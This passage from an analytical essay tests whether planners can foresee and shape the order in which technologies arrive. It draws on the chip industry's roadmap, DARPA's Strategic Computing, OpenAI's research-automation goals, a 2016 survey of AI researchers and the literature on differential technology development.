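These may not be fair tests if the numbers were targets. The 2012 date for 450 mm wafers was openly meant to get people working. Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008) describes that edition's transistor projections as "driven by meeting key targets". A researcher who looked into the 2007 revision of the clock tables asked several industry insiders whether the earlier editions had failed to foresee the end of rising clock speeds, or whether the drafters had set ambitious targets and given them up only when defeat was inevitable. Most of the replies were about the technical causes. Only Robert Dennard, whose 1974 paper had set out how transistors should behave as they shrink, addressed the question itself. He wrote that he couldn't comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", and that betting against Moore's law had often been a losing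 game.

Dennard's second remark is a decent argument for optimistic targets. Suppose a supplier gains 5 if it prepares for a new generation that arrives, and loses 1 if it prepares for one that doesn't. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of arrival is above one in six. The supplier can therefore sensibly plan for a generation it doesn't expect to arrive, and so can a roadmap's drafters.

This defence has limits. The foreword to the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) states that the document "predicts the main trends" over 15 years, and Kahng lists "requirement" against "prediction" as one of the roadmap's standing tensions. The 2005 lithography chapter ranks the competing methods by how probable each is, which makes EUV in 2013 a forecast. Ambition also can't explain the 1999 edition's errors on half pitch, because ambitious targets should come out too early and these came out too late.

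A fair way to score a roadmap is to decide which entries are forecasts and which are targets before the results are in. Otherwise its defenders can label entries as forecasts when they succeed and as targets when they fail. Most entries can be sorted by the roadmap's colour coding. An entry should count as a forecast if its colour means that a manufacturable solution exists or is known, or if it has a probability attached. A red cell, which means that nobody has a solution, should count as a target.

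The forecasts can then be compared with a simple rule, such as extending the recent trend. The 2001 edition's half-pitch forecast for 2016 was much more accurate than that rule. Its clock table was also more accurate, since doubling every two years would have led to 108 GHz in 2013, but the table's own figure was still at least 2.5 times too high. Targets should instead be judged by whether the drafters identified the right missing technology and how quickly they revised the target when evidence showed it was unlikely to be met. A red cell should not be counted as a prediction of failure. Semiconductor Digest described the red cells of the 1999 edition as a brick wall at 70 nm in 2008, and chipmakers got past it.

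By this standard, the EUV dates were poor forecasts, but the account of the obstacles was good. The clock table does badly even as a target. The 2005 edition projected that frequency would grow 17% a year until 2022, but Naffziger (2006) was a talk on why frequencies had levelled off at around 4 GHz. The drafters also had a lower projection available. Kahng's chart includes a scenario from the 2000 update that assumes no innovation beyond shorter gates. In that scenario, frequency reaches only 4.8 GHz in about 2014, though its figure for 2005 was far too low.

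The semiconductor roadmap handled the insulation between a chip's wires better. Signals travel faster when the insulation has a lower dielectric constant, and the 1999 edition called for a constant between 1.6 and 2.2 by 2005. The 2001 edition relaxed this target to between 2.5 and 3.0, partly because designers had found ways to manage with a smaller reduction.

Leaving a bad target in a roadmap does harm because other people plan around it. The 2001 edition notes that the roadmap had turned past clock trends into requirements for future transistors, and that these requirements led to very thin insulating layers and large leakage currents. The pursuit of higher clock speeds was therefore making the heat problem worse.

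### Errors of date and errors of order

A roadmap can be wrong about dates, when something arrives earlier or later than planned, or about order, when two things arrive in the opposite sequence or the one due first never arrives. Only errors about order directly threaten a plan to have a safeguard working before a dangerous capability arrives.

The half-pitch errors were only errors of date, but the roadmap also got the order of some advances wrong. The 157 nm method was due before EUV and never came into use. EUV was years late, which also changed the order. The 2001 edition projected that 45 nm would require EUV or a rival, but chipmakers reached 45 nm and then 32 nm without EUV. The same edition paired a 45 nm half pitch with a clock frequency of 11.5 GHz, but by 2015 the half pitch was close to half that size and clocks were still far below 11.5 GHz. The 450 mm wafers were due at the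 same time as a 32 nm half pitch, which the industry passed while still using 300 mm wafers. This error did little harm, because the smaller features didn't depend on larger wafers.

The drafters did get some uncertain orders right. They expected chips with several cores to come before clocks of 10 GHz, for instance.

Whether a roadmap gets the order of two technologies right depends as much on the gap between their predicted dates as on the accuracy of those dates. Suppose planners expect two technologies to arrive three years apart, and the errors on the two dates are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ. The error on the gap then has a standard deviation of σ√2. If σ is one year, the predicted order has a 98% chance of being right. If σ is six years, which is closer to the record on EUV, the chance falls to 64%, not much better than a coin toss. A roadmap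 can therefore be accurate enough for budgeting but of little use for predicting which of two technologies will arrive first.

Timing errors for successive steps on one path are correlated. If 65 nm is late, 45 nm will probably be late too, so the predicted order holds even when every date is wrong. For competing methods, the errors can go in opposite directions. The success of immersion lithography removed the reason for 157 nm light and made EUV less urgent for chipmakers.

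The ITRS was therefore reliable about successive steps on a path the industry already knew. Some of that accuracy came from control rather than foresight, because chipmakers helped set the dates and could then work towards them. The roadmap was unreliable about which of several untried methods would win, and about trends limited by another part of the system, as clock speed was by heat. A safeguard and a dangerous AI capability may come from separate lines of research, so predicting which will be ready first is more like choosing between 157 nm light and EUV in 2001 than predicting that 65 nm chips will come before 45 nm chips.

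## Plans and expert forecasts for the order of AI capabilities

The chip roadmap's drafters knew which methods they were choosing between, but planners who have tried to schedule AI have often had to set dates for abilities that nobody knew how to build. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, made one of the most ambitious attempts with its Strategic Computing programme, which ran from 1983 to 1993.

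### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

The main chart in DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) arranges technologies in layers. Networks and chip-making services are at the bottom, with microchips above them and new kinds of computer above those. The next layer contains four abilities: vision, speech, natural language and expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. Three military applications are at the top. DARPA intended to give the army a vehicle that drove itself across country, the air force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the navy a system for managing battles.

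The planners started with the applications and estimated what technology each would need by extrapolating from laboratory experiments. In one experiment, a robot needed 15 minutes of computing for every metre it moved along a corridor. To move at walking pace, it would have needed a computer about a thousand times faster. The army's vehicle was supposed to reach 60 km/h, which by the same arithmetic would have required a computer about 15,000 times faster. The planners estimated that the vehicle's vision would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, when the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million.

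They then gave each ability a series of dated goals. These are the ones for vision and speech:

| Fiscal year | Vision | Speech recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Recognise simple terrain and crude objects | 100 words from a known speaker, in severe noise |
| 1988 | Match landmarks to a map in simple terrain | Sentences from 1,000 words, adapting to the speaker, in low noise |
| 1989 | | Connected speech from 200 words, any speaker, in severe noise |
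| 1990 | Match landmarks and obstacles in complex terrain | |
| 1992 | Carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings | Sentences from 10,000 words, any speaker, in moderate noise |

DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years, starting with $50 million in 1984 and rising to $150 million in 1986. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, puts the final cost at just over $1 billion.

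They also explain where the dates came from. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, thought research was too unpredictable for a detailed schedule. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, wanted one to help persuade Congress to support the programme. Kahn gave in and asked specialists, most of whom already had ties to DARPA, what their fields could achieve in five or ten years with enough money. The dates were therefore partly forecasts and partly a way to win support, and many came from people whose fields stood to receive the money.

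Speech recognition met its final goal. By the end of the programme, researchers had systems that recognised continuous speech from any speaker, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Work on natural language also did better than planned. Vision fell furthest short, and by 1987 DARPA's managers no longer expected it to be good enough for reconnaissance in changing surroundings. In 1983 it would have been reasonable to predict the opposite result. DARPA had withdrawn its support for speech research in 1976 because progress was slow, and a book by the vision researcher David Marr had just persuaded many people that high-level computer vision was within reach.

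Faster computers helped vision less than any other part of the AI work. They could process the images, but nobody had an algorithm that could interpret them as quickly and accurately as a person. The planners had carefully worked out how many instructions per second the vehicle would need, but computing speed turned out not to be the main obstacle.

The applications also had mixed results. The navy got two useful expert systems for planning and analysis, but DARPA cancelled the pilot's assistant before it was finished. DARPA had also wanted a general-purpose expert system, a shell that developers could fill with the rules of any field. It never got one, and developers wrote software for each application instead. The navy's systems arrived without a technology that the planners had expected them to use, just as chips reached 45 nm without EUV.

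The vehicle met its dated goals for a while. In November 1987 it averaged 14 km/h in a demonstration that required only 10. The next day a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project, and one member complained that the contractor spent much of its effort "shopping" for existing techniques that would get it through the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the vehicle a few months later. A planner who looked only at the dates would have thought the vision work was on schedule.

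Roland and Shiman's explanation is that DARPA tried to connect components that did not exist yet. They contrast this with the Apollo spacecraft, whose parts already existed or could soon be developed, so managers could put more money into whichever one fell behind. More money couldn't speed up vision in the same way, because nobody knew what to spend it on. This is a serious objection to premise 2, though the programme was not a clean test of it, because DARPA cut the budget in the mid-1980s and the managers and their ideas of how to run it kept changing. But these problems affected speech as well as vision, so they don't explain why speech succeeded and vision failed.

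Strategic Computing was partly a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the Japanese trade ministry launched in 1982 as a ten-year plan for computers that would reason by logical inference. According to Roland and Shiman, a major motive for the Japanese project was machine translation. The project improved Japan's computing infrastructure, but the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the following decade. Even before the United States responded, some supporters of Strategic Computing thought the Japanese had chosen the wrong direction. The project's engineers built special machines for logical inference, but cheaper general-purpose computers caught up with them.

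The Fifth Generation did have a large effect on its rivals. Roland and Shiman write that many in Congress found it more alarming than the Soviet Union, and American researchers used it to argue for more funding. A published plan can therefore speed up the work of people who never agreed to it. This gives some support to premise 1, that a shared roadmap changes what developers do, but it also means that publishing a date for a dangerous capability could lead others to speed up instead of waiting.

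Neither plan made neural networks, the method behind most of today's AI, central. A later vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University, a DARPA contractor, used them and drove at up to 100 km/h on the highway. Roland and Shiman note that Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks.

### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI has set the best-known dated goals in AI today. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that Altman, who runs the company, announced two of them in a livestream in October 2025: an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026, and a full AI researcher by 2028.

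On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its first goal, an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is now March 2028.

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. Of these, the definition matters most. Six months before the deadline, *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* said the promised system would run experiments autonomously and make small scientific discoveries. If that description was fair, the goal had become easier by September, since a system can carry out well-defined tasks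 under human direction without discovering anything.

OpenAI also publishes success rates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates for October, the month after the company declared the goal met. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

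An AI intern that finishes a third of the day-long jobs unaided may still be useful, and OpenAI's definition allows for human direction. In its September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. But the success rates are hard to interpret. For that report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and it left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, and can fall while the agents improve if researchers become more ambitious.

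It is also unclear how much difference the goal made. *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* cites a report in *MIT Technology Review* that OpenAI had reorganised its whole research effort around the goal. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, though Jungco (2026) warns in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* against reading that as three extra researchers.

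The goal was about research, so OpenAI's other departments offer a rough comparison. *How agents are transforming work* reports that median agent use among the company's active researchers was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. It was 32 times higher in customer support and 27 times higher in engineering. Most of the growth in research would therefore probably have happened without the goal, because the agents had become more useful. The larger rise among researchers may be partly due to the goal, or it may only be that researchers are quick to try new tools.

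These goals are more like a product plan than a technology roadmap. The company that sets them also controls much of what is needed to meet them, so their success is weak evidence that anyone can foresee when AI capabilities will arrive. The goals also show how setting a date for one capability and not another can favour the one with the date. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists fully autonomous AI research among its three grave risks. OpenAI wants its researcher to work under human supervision and hopes it will help with safety research. But the September report gives a month for the automated researcher and no date for the methods that would keep it under control, and OpenAI concedes that it cannot assume safety progress will keep pace.

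### What AI researchers expected in 2016

Forecasts by people outside any one project test foresight better, because the forecasters can do little to make them come true. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed the researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They contacted 1,634 people in spring 2016, and 352 replied.

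The questions covered 32 tasks, and each task went to a random group of at least 24 respondents. The wording was fairly exact. For example, a machine had to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", and an AI-written history essay had to get high marks at high school and pass a plagiarism detector. Half the respondents gave the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the others gave the probability that it would be feasible within fixed numbers of years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

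On this measure, the respondents expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be feasible within ten years. They expected poker in 3.6 years, laundry in 5.6, the history essay in 9.6, a best-selling novel in 33 and research mathematics in 43.

The respondents were much less sure than these decimals suggest. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces some of the individual answers from 2016. Thirteen people estimated how long it would be until a robot had an even chance of assembling any LEGO set, and their answers ranged from zero to 60 years, with a median of ten. The median was also ten years for writing a Top 40 song, transcribing speech, and explaining moves in a computer game. Many people probably used ten years to mean "a while, but not forever", so small differences between the published medians mean very little.

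Answers about AI as a whole depended heavily on the wording. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about every *occupation*, the answer was 122 years. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. The respondents thought their own work would be especially hard to automate. Their median forecast for automating the job of AI researcher was 80 years among those who had studied in Europe, 109 in Asia and 124 in North America. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher 12 years after the survey, though replacing AI researchers entirely would be harder than meeting that goal.

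Grace and her co-authors asked the same 32 questions again in 2022 and 2023. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the expected dates for 21 tasks moved earlier between the two surveys and the dates for 11 moved later. The average change was one year earlier, with a standard deviation of two years. Forecasts that shift this much in a single year, and in different directions, are weak evidence of the order of tasks expected only a year or two apart.

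### Counting the pairs in the wrong order

The 2016 forecasts are now old enough to check. The table lists eight tasks whose outcome is reasonably clear, in the order the respondents expected them to arrive. For each task, the last column shows how many tasks further down the table arrived before it.

| Task | Median forecast, years from 2016 | Reached | Tasks expected later that came first |
|---|---|---|---|
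| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 | 2019 | 0 |
| Fold laundry like a shop worker | 5.6 | Not by the end of 2025 | 5 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 7.8 | 2022 | 2 |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 | 2021 | 1 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 | Not by the end of 2025 | 3 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 8.8 | 2020 | 0 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 9.6 | 2023 | 0 |
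| Match the best entrants in the Putnam contest | 33.8 | 2025 | 0 |

Eight tasks make 28 pairs. The order of laundry and LEGO is undecided, since neither had arrived by the end of 2025, which leaves 27. The respondents got

5 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 11

of them wrong, or 41%. Random guessing would get about half wrong.

In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, and in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. OpenAI's Codex could write simple Python programs in 2021, its Whisper model could transcribe speech nearly as well as humans in 2022, and GPT-4 could write good school essays in 2023. In 2025, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest so hard that most entrants score very little. The best human score on that paper was 90. Robots could fold clothes by 2025, but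 not as fast as a shop worker.

Some of these dates are debatable, especially the one for transcription, but moving that date anywhere between 2019 and 2024 would keep the number of wrong pairs between 9 and 12. The choice of tasks affects the percentage more. StarCraft is missing because DeepMind's program reached the top league in 2019 without showing that it could beat the very best players half the time. Research mathematics is missing because the question required the AI to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. But AI was proving publishable theorems by 2026, so the forecast of 43 years already looks far too long.

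Eight of the 11 wrongly ordered pairs set a physical task against an intellectual one, and all eight errors come from expecting robots with skilled hands too soon. The other three pairs involve transcription, Python and Atari, whose forecasts were all within a year of each other, so getting their order wrong is excusable.

The forecast order was most wrong for laundry and the Putnam. Respondents expected AI to manage laundry 28 years before the Putnam, but it managed the Putnam first. If the two dates had independent errors with a standard deviation of six years each, as in the earlier example based on EUV, a predicted gap of 28 years would be reversed only about once in 2,000 cases. The actual errors were much larger and went in opposite directions. The Putnam result came about 25 years early, and laundry was already at least three years late.

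The list came from the best survey available in 2016. Someone planning for safety that year could reasonably have used it to argue, wrongly, that there was plenty of time before AI could do difficult mathematics and that household robots needed attention first.

### Why the order is hard to foresee

One reason is that a single general method can work for many tasks at once. The respondents in 2016 gave separate forecasts for writing code, writing essays and solving contest problems, which were then largely separate fields of research. Large language models, which developers first train to predict text, turned out to be able to do all of them. The forecasts for the Python, history essay and Putnam tasks spanned nearly 26 years, but AI did all three between 2021 and 2025.

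Forecasters who consider one task at a time tend to ask what that task requires and how quickly the researchers working on it are progressing. This works if each task needs its own solution. When one method serves several tasks, it is more useful to ask which tasks the method can handle, but nobody could have answered that in 2016 because the method did not exist yet. Strategic Computing had the same weakness, since its chart had a line of development for each ability and no place for a technique that might serve them all.

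The other reason is that people judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for them. Most adults can fold a shirt and very few can solve a Putnam problem, so it seems natural that a machine would fold shirts first. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers were closer to matching adults on intelligence tests than to matching a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and people do these things so well that they don't notice the difficulty. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are not especially good at it.

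Developers can also train a model on an enormous amount of existing text, but no comparable record exists of what hands feel and do as they fold a shirt. Mathematical answers are easy to check, sometimes by computer, so a model can try millions of problems and learn from the results, while a robot has to pick up a shirt each time it practices folding.

A rule that intellectual tasks come before physical ones would have put all 12 mixed pairs in the right order, while the respondents got four right. They could have used this rule, since Moravec's remark and the failure of the army's vehicle were both about 30 years old by then, but choosing a rule is easier after seeing the results. The rule also wouldn't help with the orderings that matter most for safety, such as whether a way of inspecting AI systems will be ready before highly capable agents, because both involve intellectual work.

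### Trends within one ability

Grace and colleagues answered this kind of pessimism by arguing that forecasters could extend long-run trends instead of guessing at breakthroughs. They accepted that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable and that experts had forecast politics less accurately than crude extrapolation did. But long-run progress in many technologies had been remarkably regular, and they saw the same regularity in AI's performance at games, computer vision and certain logic problems.

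A newer example is the length of the tasks that AI can handle, measured by how long they take a person. According to an OpenAI report of January 2026, this length had been doubling about every seven months. In 2022 the best models could reliably do tasks of about a minute. If the trend continues, getting from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks will take a little over five doublings, or about three years.

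The order along such a trend is hardly in doubt, because models normally manage one-hour tasks before similar 40-hour ones. OpenAI's success rates fit this pattern, since its agents did better on two-to-four-hour tasks than on four-to-eight-hour ones in both March and October. But length doesn't settle the order of different kinds of task, as the gap between 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing serving code shows. Premise 2 therefore holds reasonably well for successive levels of one ability, as it did for successive generations of chips, but poorly for different kinds of ability.

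Even a regular trend can change speed. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and concludes that the company appears to have crossed this threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

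If the seven-month doubling time were halved, the step from one-hour to 40-hour tasks would take about 19 months instead of 37. The one-hour tasks would still come first. But a safeguard due in 30 months, which would have arrived seven months before the 40-hour tasks on the old trend, would arrive 11 months after them on the new one unless work on it sped up too. To predict whether the safeguard will arrive first, planners would need a trend for it as well, and some reason to think that whatever speeds up one will also speed up the other.

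## Deciding which technologies should come first

Premise 3 is that planners can know in advance which order of technologies is safer. Without that knowledge, they couldn't improve the order even if they knew when every technology would arrive. People have long acted on such judgements. Sandberg describes the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period who hoped to make wars of aggression impractical. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege. This may be the earliest attempt to reduce the harm from some technologies by spreading others.

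### Two definitions of differential technology development

Bostrom named the idea "differential technological development" in 2002. He advised slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. For nanotechnology, it meant deploying defences before many independent powers could acquire offensive nanotechnology. Bostrom considered a development neutral if it helped attack and defence equally, unless it came from a country "we identify as responsible". In that case, he welcomed the extra lead over potential enemies.

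This definition divides technologies into dangerous and beneficial ones. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Sandberg proposed a definition based on the relations between technologies instead. They defined differential technology development as changing when technologies arrive to take advantage of the ways one reduces the risk from another. Under their definition, a technology is protective only in relation to another. They also included substitutes, which replace a risky technology instead of defending against it.

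Later versions of their paper claim less for the idea. The 2022 version presented it as a principle, but in the 2023 revision Sandberg and the same co-authors call it "one lens" for finding ways to reduce a specific risk, which policymakers should weigh against other considerations. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the journal version, drops the old name. When Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues announced the first draft on a web forum, they also saw merit in treating methods and institutional designs as technologies. This broader definition would matter for AI, where a safeguard may be a testing procedure rather than a device.

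All the versions require two abilities, which are to anticipate what a technology will do and to change its timing. Their verdict is that both are "sometimes viable". The paper divides the relevant technologies into four categories:

| Category | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Makes some harm likelier or worse | Research that makes a virus spread more easily |
| Safety | Modifies a risky technology so that it does less harm | Electronic locks on nuclear weapons |
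| Defensive | Reduces the harm without modifying the risky technology | A vaccine against the virus |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of coal |

These categories overlap a little. Sandberg counts seat belts and airbags as defensive because they don't change the basic car, but they would fit just as well under safety. In AI, interpretability would be a safety technology if developers used it to correct the problems they found, and whole brain emulation would be a substitute for trained AI.

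### Why order matters even if everything gets invented

The technology completion conjecture, which Sandberg takes from Bostrom, is that people will eventually acquire every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research and development effectively stop. Taken literally, this is false, because resources are finite and there are far too many possible machines to build them all. Sandberg doesn't think that matters much, because the worry is that a civilisation will eventually be able to do anything significant that somebody in it, possibly just a small group, wants to do.

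If the conjecture is true, nobody can keep a dangerous technology away forever, but that doesn't determine when it will arrive. Charles Babbage envisaged a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. Workshops at the time could probably have made the parts accurately enough, but most of the machine wasn't built until 1991. Delays that long leave a lot of room to change the order in which technologies arrive.

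The order determines how long people are exposed to a danger without protection. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a dangerous technology has a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe until a safeguard is in use, and no chance afterwards. If the safeguard comes ten years after the danger, the chance of a catastrophe is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

The chance is about 4% if it comes two years after, and zero if it comes first. Both technologies arrive in all three cases, as the conjecture requires.

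Technologies that arrive early also tend to attract investment and set the standards and regulations that later ones have to fit. Sandberg imagines a history in which people developed space rockets before they discovered radioactivity. They might have had settlements beyond Earth by the time they built nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war would then have been much less likely to kill everyone.

### Bans that hold and safeguards that work

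Sandberg reviews many attempts to hold a technology back, including Canada's ban on margarine, which lasted from 1886 to 1949 and owed a lot to the dairy industry. Bans tend to hold when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities (or its use is obvious), when few people want it, and when a single authority can decide and enforce. Bans on human reproductive cloning have held mainly because so few people want it. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption and largely failed, because anyone could copy the software. Nuclear weapons are in between, because the basic secrets got out but the materials and key components remained hard to obtain.

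None of these bans was fully effective, and Bostrom took that as a reason to look for other approaches, since a single violation could be fatal with something like self-replicating machines. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, finds this too dismissive. House locks won't stop a determined burglar, but they are still worth having. Nielsen thinks public opposition has probably stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology by making them expensive to develop. Even an imperfect ban may be enough if it holds until the safeguard is working.

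For bringing a safeguard forward, Sandberg gives these conditions:

- People can judge its effects correctly. This is easiest when it acts directly on the problem and hardest when it is a general-purpose technology.
- Several funders assess it, so that at least one is likely to support it.
- Extra effort can speed it up. Neglected fields are promising, especially unglamorous ones, and so are those with an existing technical core to improve.
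- Research policy can influence it, since some things don't respond to grants.
- It substantially reduces the danger, and it can spread to wherever the danger is.
- People can make the safeguard itself safe.

The first condition is nearly the same as premise 3, and the history of such judgements is discouraging. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet scientist, studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design the stealth bomber.

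Some dangers are easier to foresee than others. People could tell long before anyone built a nuclear bomb that it would be far more destructive than an ordinary one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Sandberg adds that foresight is easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly, because people can watch what the early versions do. The effects of AI as a whole are harder to foresee because it is about as general-purpose as a technology can be. The effects of a particular safeguard against a particular AI danger may be much easier to foresee.

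### The unilateralist's curse

Sometimes a single actor can cause a worldwide effect alone, for example by publishing a dangerous secret or releasing a new organism. Suppose that a release would do more harm than good, and that everyone who could carry it out means well but has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. If *n* of them judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

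1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 5% for one actor, 40% for ten and 92% for 50. This is the unilateralist's curse. Adding more well-meaning people makes the harmful release more likely, because it takes only one mistake.

The same arithmetic is behind Sandberg's point that one willing funder can be enough for a protective technology. Suppose a safeguard deserves funding, but each of ten funders has an 80% chance of failing to see that. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. Funders who all take the same advice will often make the same mistake, so it helps to have funders who think differently.

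The advantage also exists only if the technology is protective. A funder who mistakes a harmful technology for a safeguard is in the same position as the person who releases the organism, and having many enthusiastic funders makes that mistake more likely too.

### Disagreements about what is protective

Well-informed people often disagree about which technologies are defensive. Nielsen reports hearing some people call a technology obviously defensive and others call the same technology obviously offensive. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield was supposed to protect American cities, but many analysts thought it would make the United States less afraid of retaliation and so more willing to strike first, and might provoke the Soviet Union to act rashly. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with advanced AI, or they might give companies and governments a way to influence what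 people think.

Geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate, might limit global warming, but it might also disrupt the Indian monsoon and the food supply of much of the world's population. Even substitutes can be hard to classify. *Beyond defensive technology* mentions the view that a cyberattack is a substitute for war, since a state may use one to get its way with less provocation.

Bostrom's original paper is a hard case too. Besides counting early superintelligence as protective, it listed surveillance among the technologies to pursue vigorously. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective, and expects surveillance to increase risk by default. In 2002 people who worried publicly about such things worried more about nanotechnology, and by 2024 they worried more about superintelligence. Their opinions about what was protective may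 have changed for that reason, without anyone learning much about either technology. (Nielsen doesn't simply take the opposite view. He finds it plausible that superintelligence will turn out to be essential for developing protections.)

Bostrom argued, in part, that superintelligence would speed up nanotechnology and so shorten the interval between dangerous self-replicating machines and adequate defences against them. Nielsen replies that superintelligence might help the attackers more. Suppose the dangerous machines are ten years away and the defences fourteen, so the dangerous interval is four years. If superintelligence doubles the speed of work on both, the machines take five years and the defences seven, and the interval shrinks to two. If it quadruples the speed of work on the machines but only doubles it for the defences, the machines take two and a half years and the defences seven,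 and the interval grows to four and a half. Nobody in 2002 could tell which of these was more likely, and it isn't clear that anyone can now.

Much of the disagreement goes away under the later definition, which is based on a technology's effect on a specific risk. A missile shield lowers the risk that a missile already in flight will hit a city, but may raise the risk that somebody launches one. People who disagree about the shield can accept both effects and differ only over the size of the second, which evidence about how governments behave can help them estimate. People who seem to disagree about geoengineering may not disagree at all. Bostrom, as quoted by Nielsen, warned against forms that would let random individuals drastically alter the climate, while a supporter may be thinking of forms that only states could manage.

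Being specific doesn't remove the need to weigh one effect against another. Surveillance, for example, might make it harder to build a biological weapon in secret but easier to run a dictatorship. Sandberg also concedes that the approach fails where people see the situation as zero-sum. They may see a missile shield that way, because one country's protection weakens another's deterrent.

The answer can even change with the amount of investment. Garfinkel (2019), writing with Allan Dafoe, models ground invasions and cyberattacks, and finds that growing investment on both sides favours attack at first and defence later. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance *p* of finding any one of them. The attacker gets in through any flaw that the defender has missed, so the chance of a successful attack is

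1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰.

Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each search it with the same tool, which independently finds each flaw with probability *p*. The chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw the defender missed is 61% when *p* is 0.1 and 94% when *p* is 0.5, but only about 9% when *p* is 0.99. A tool that finds flaws therefore helps attackers while it is mediocre and defenders once it is very good, even if both sides always have the same tool.

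For technologies like this, planners can try to control who gets access first. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes that AI developers give cyber defenders priority. Developers would spread low-risk capabilities widely among important defenders, control the distribution of medium-risk ones, and restrict the most dangerous to a few selected defenders. They wouldn't have to label a tool as protective or dangerous, but they would still have to decide who counts as a defender and stop the tool from leaking.

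Premise 3 is therefore most plausible for a danger and a safeguard made specifically for it. Hardly anyone thinks it would be better to have powerful AI before a method of making it safe. The premise is much less plausible for two broad technologies, such as superintelligence and nanotechnology, each of which could make the other safer or more dangerous. Nielsen recommends that independent evaluators regularly reconsider whether a line of work is protective. They could do this for every new edition of an AI roadmap, just as the chip roadmap's drafters revised their dates.

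### Solar power

Most of these disputes don't arise with solar power, since few people doubt that it is better for the climate than coal. It is more useful as evidence about whether people can speed up a technology on purpose.

The 20% fall in module prices with every doubling of the total volume shipped means that after *n* doublings a module costs 0.8ⁿ of its original price. Suppose solar modules cost four times what buyers would pay without a subsidy. To become competitive they need

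*n* = log(1/4) ÷ log(0.8) ≈ 6.2

doublings, so manufacturers have to bring the total shipped to about 74 times its starting level. If the total doubles every two years, this takes a little over 12 years. If governments buy enough early modules to make it double every year, it takes about six. A government can therefore buy progress even if it has no idea which technical improvement will come next.

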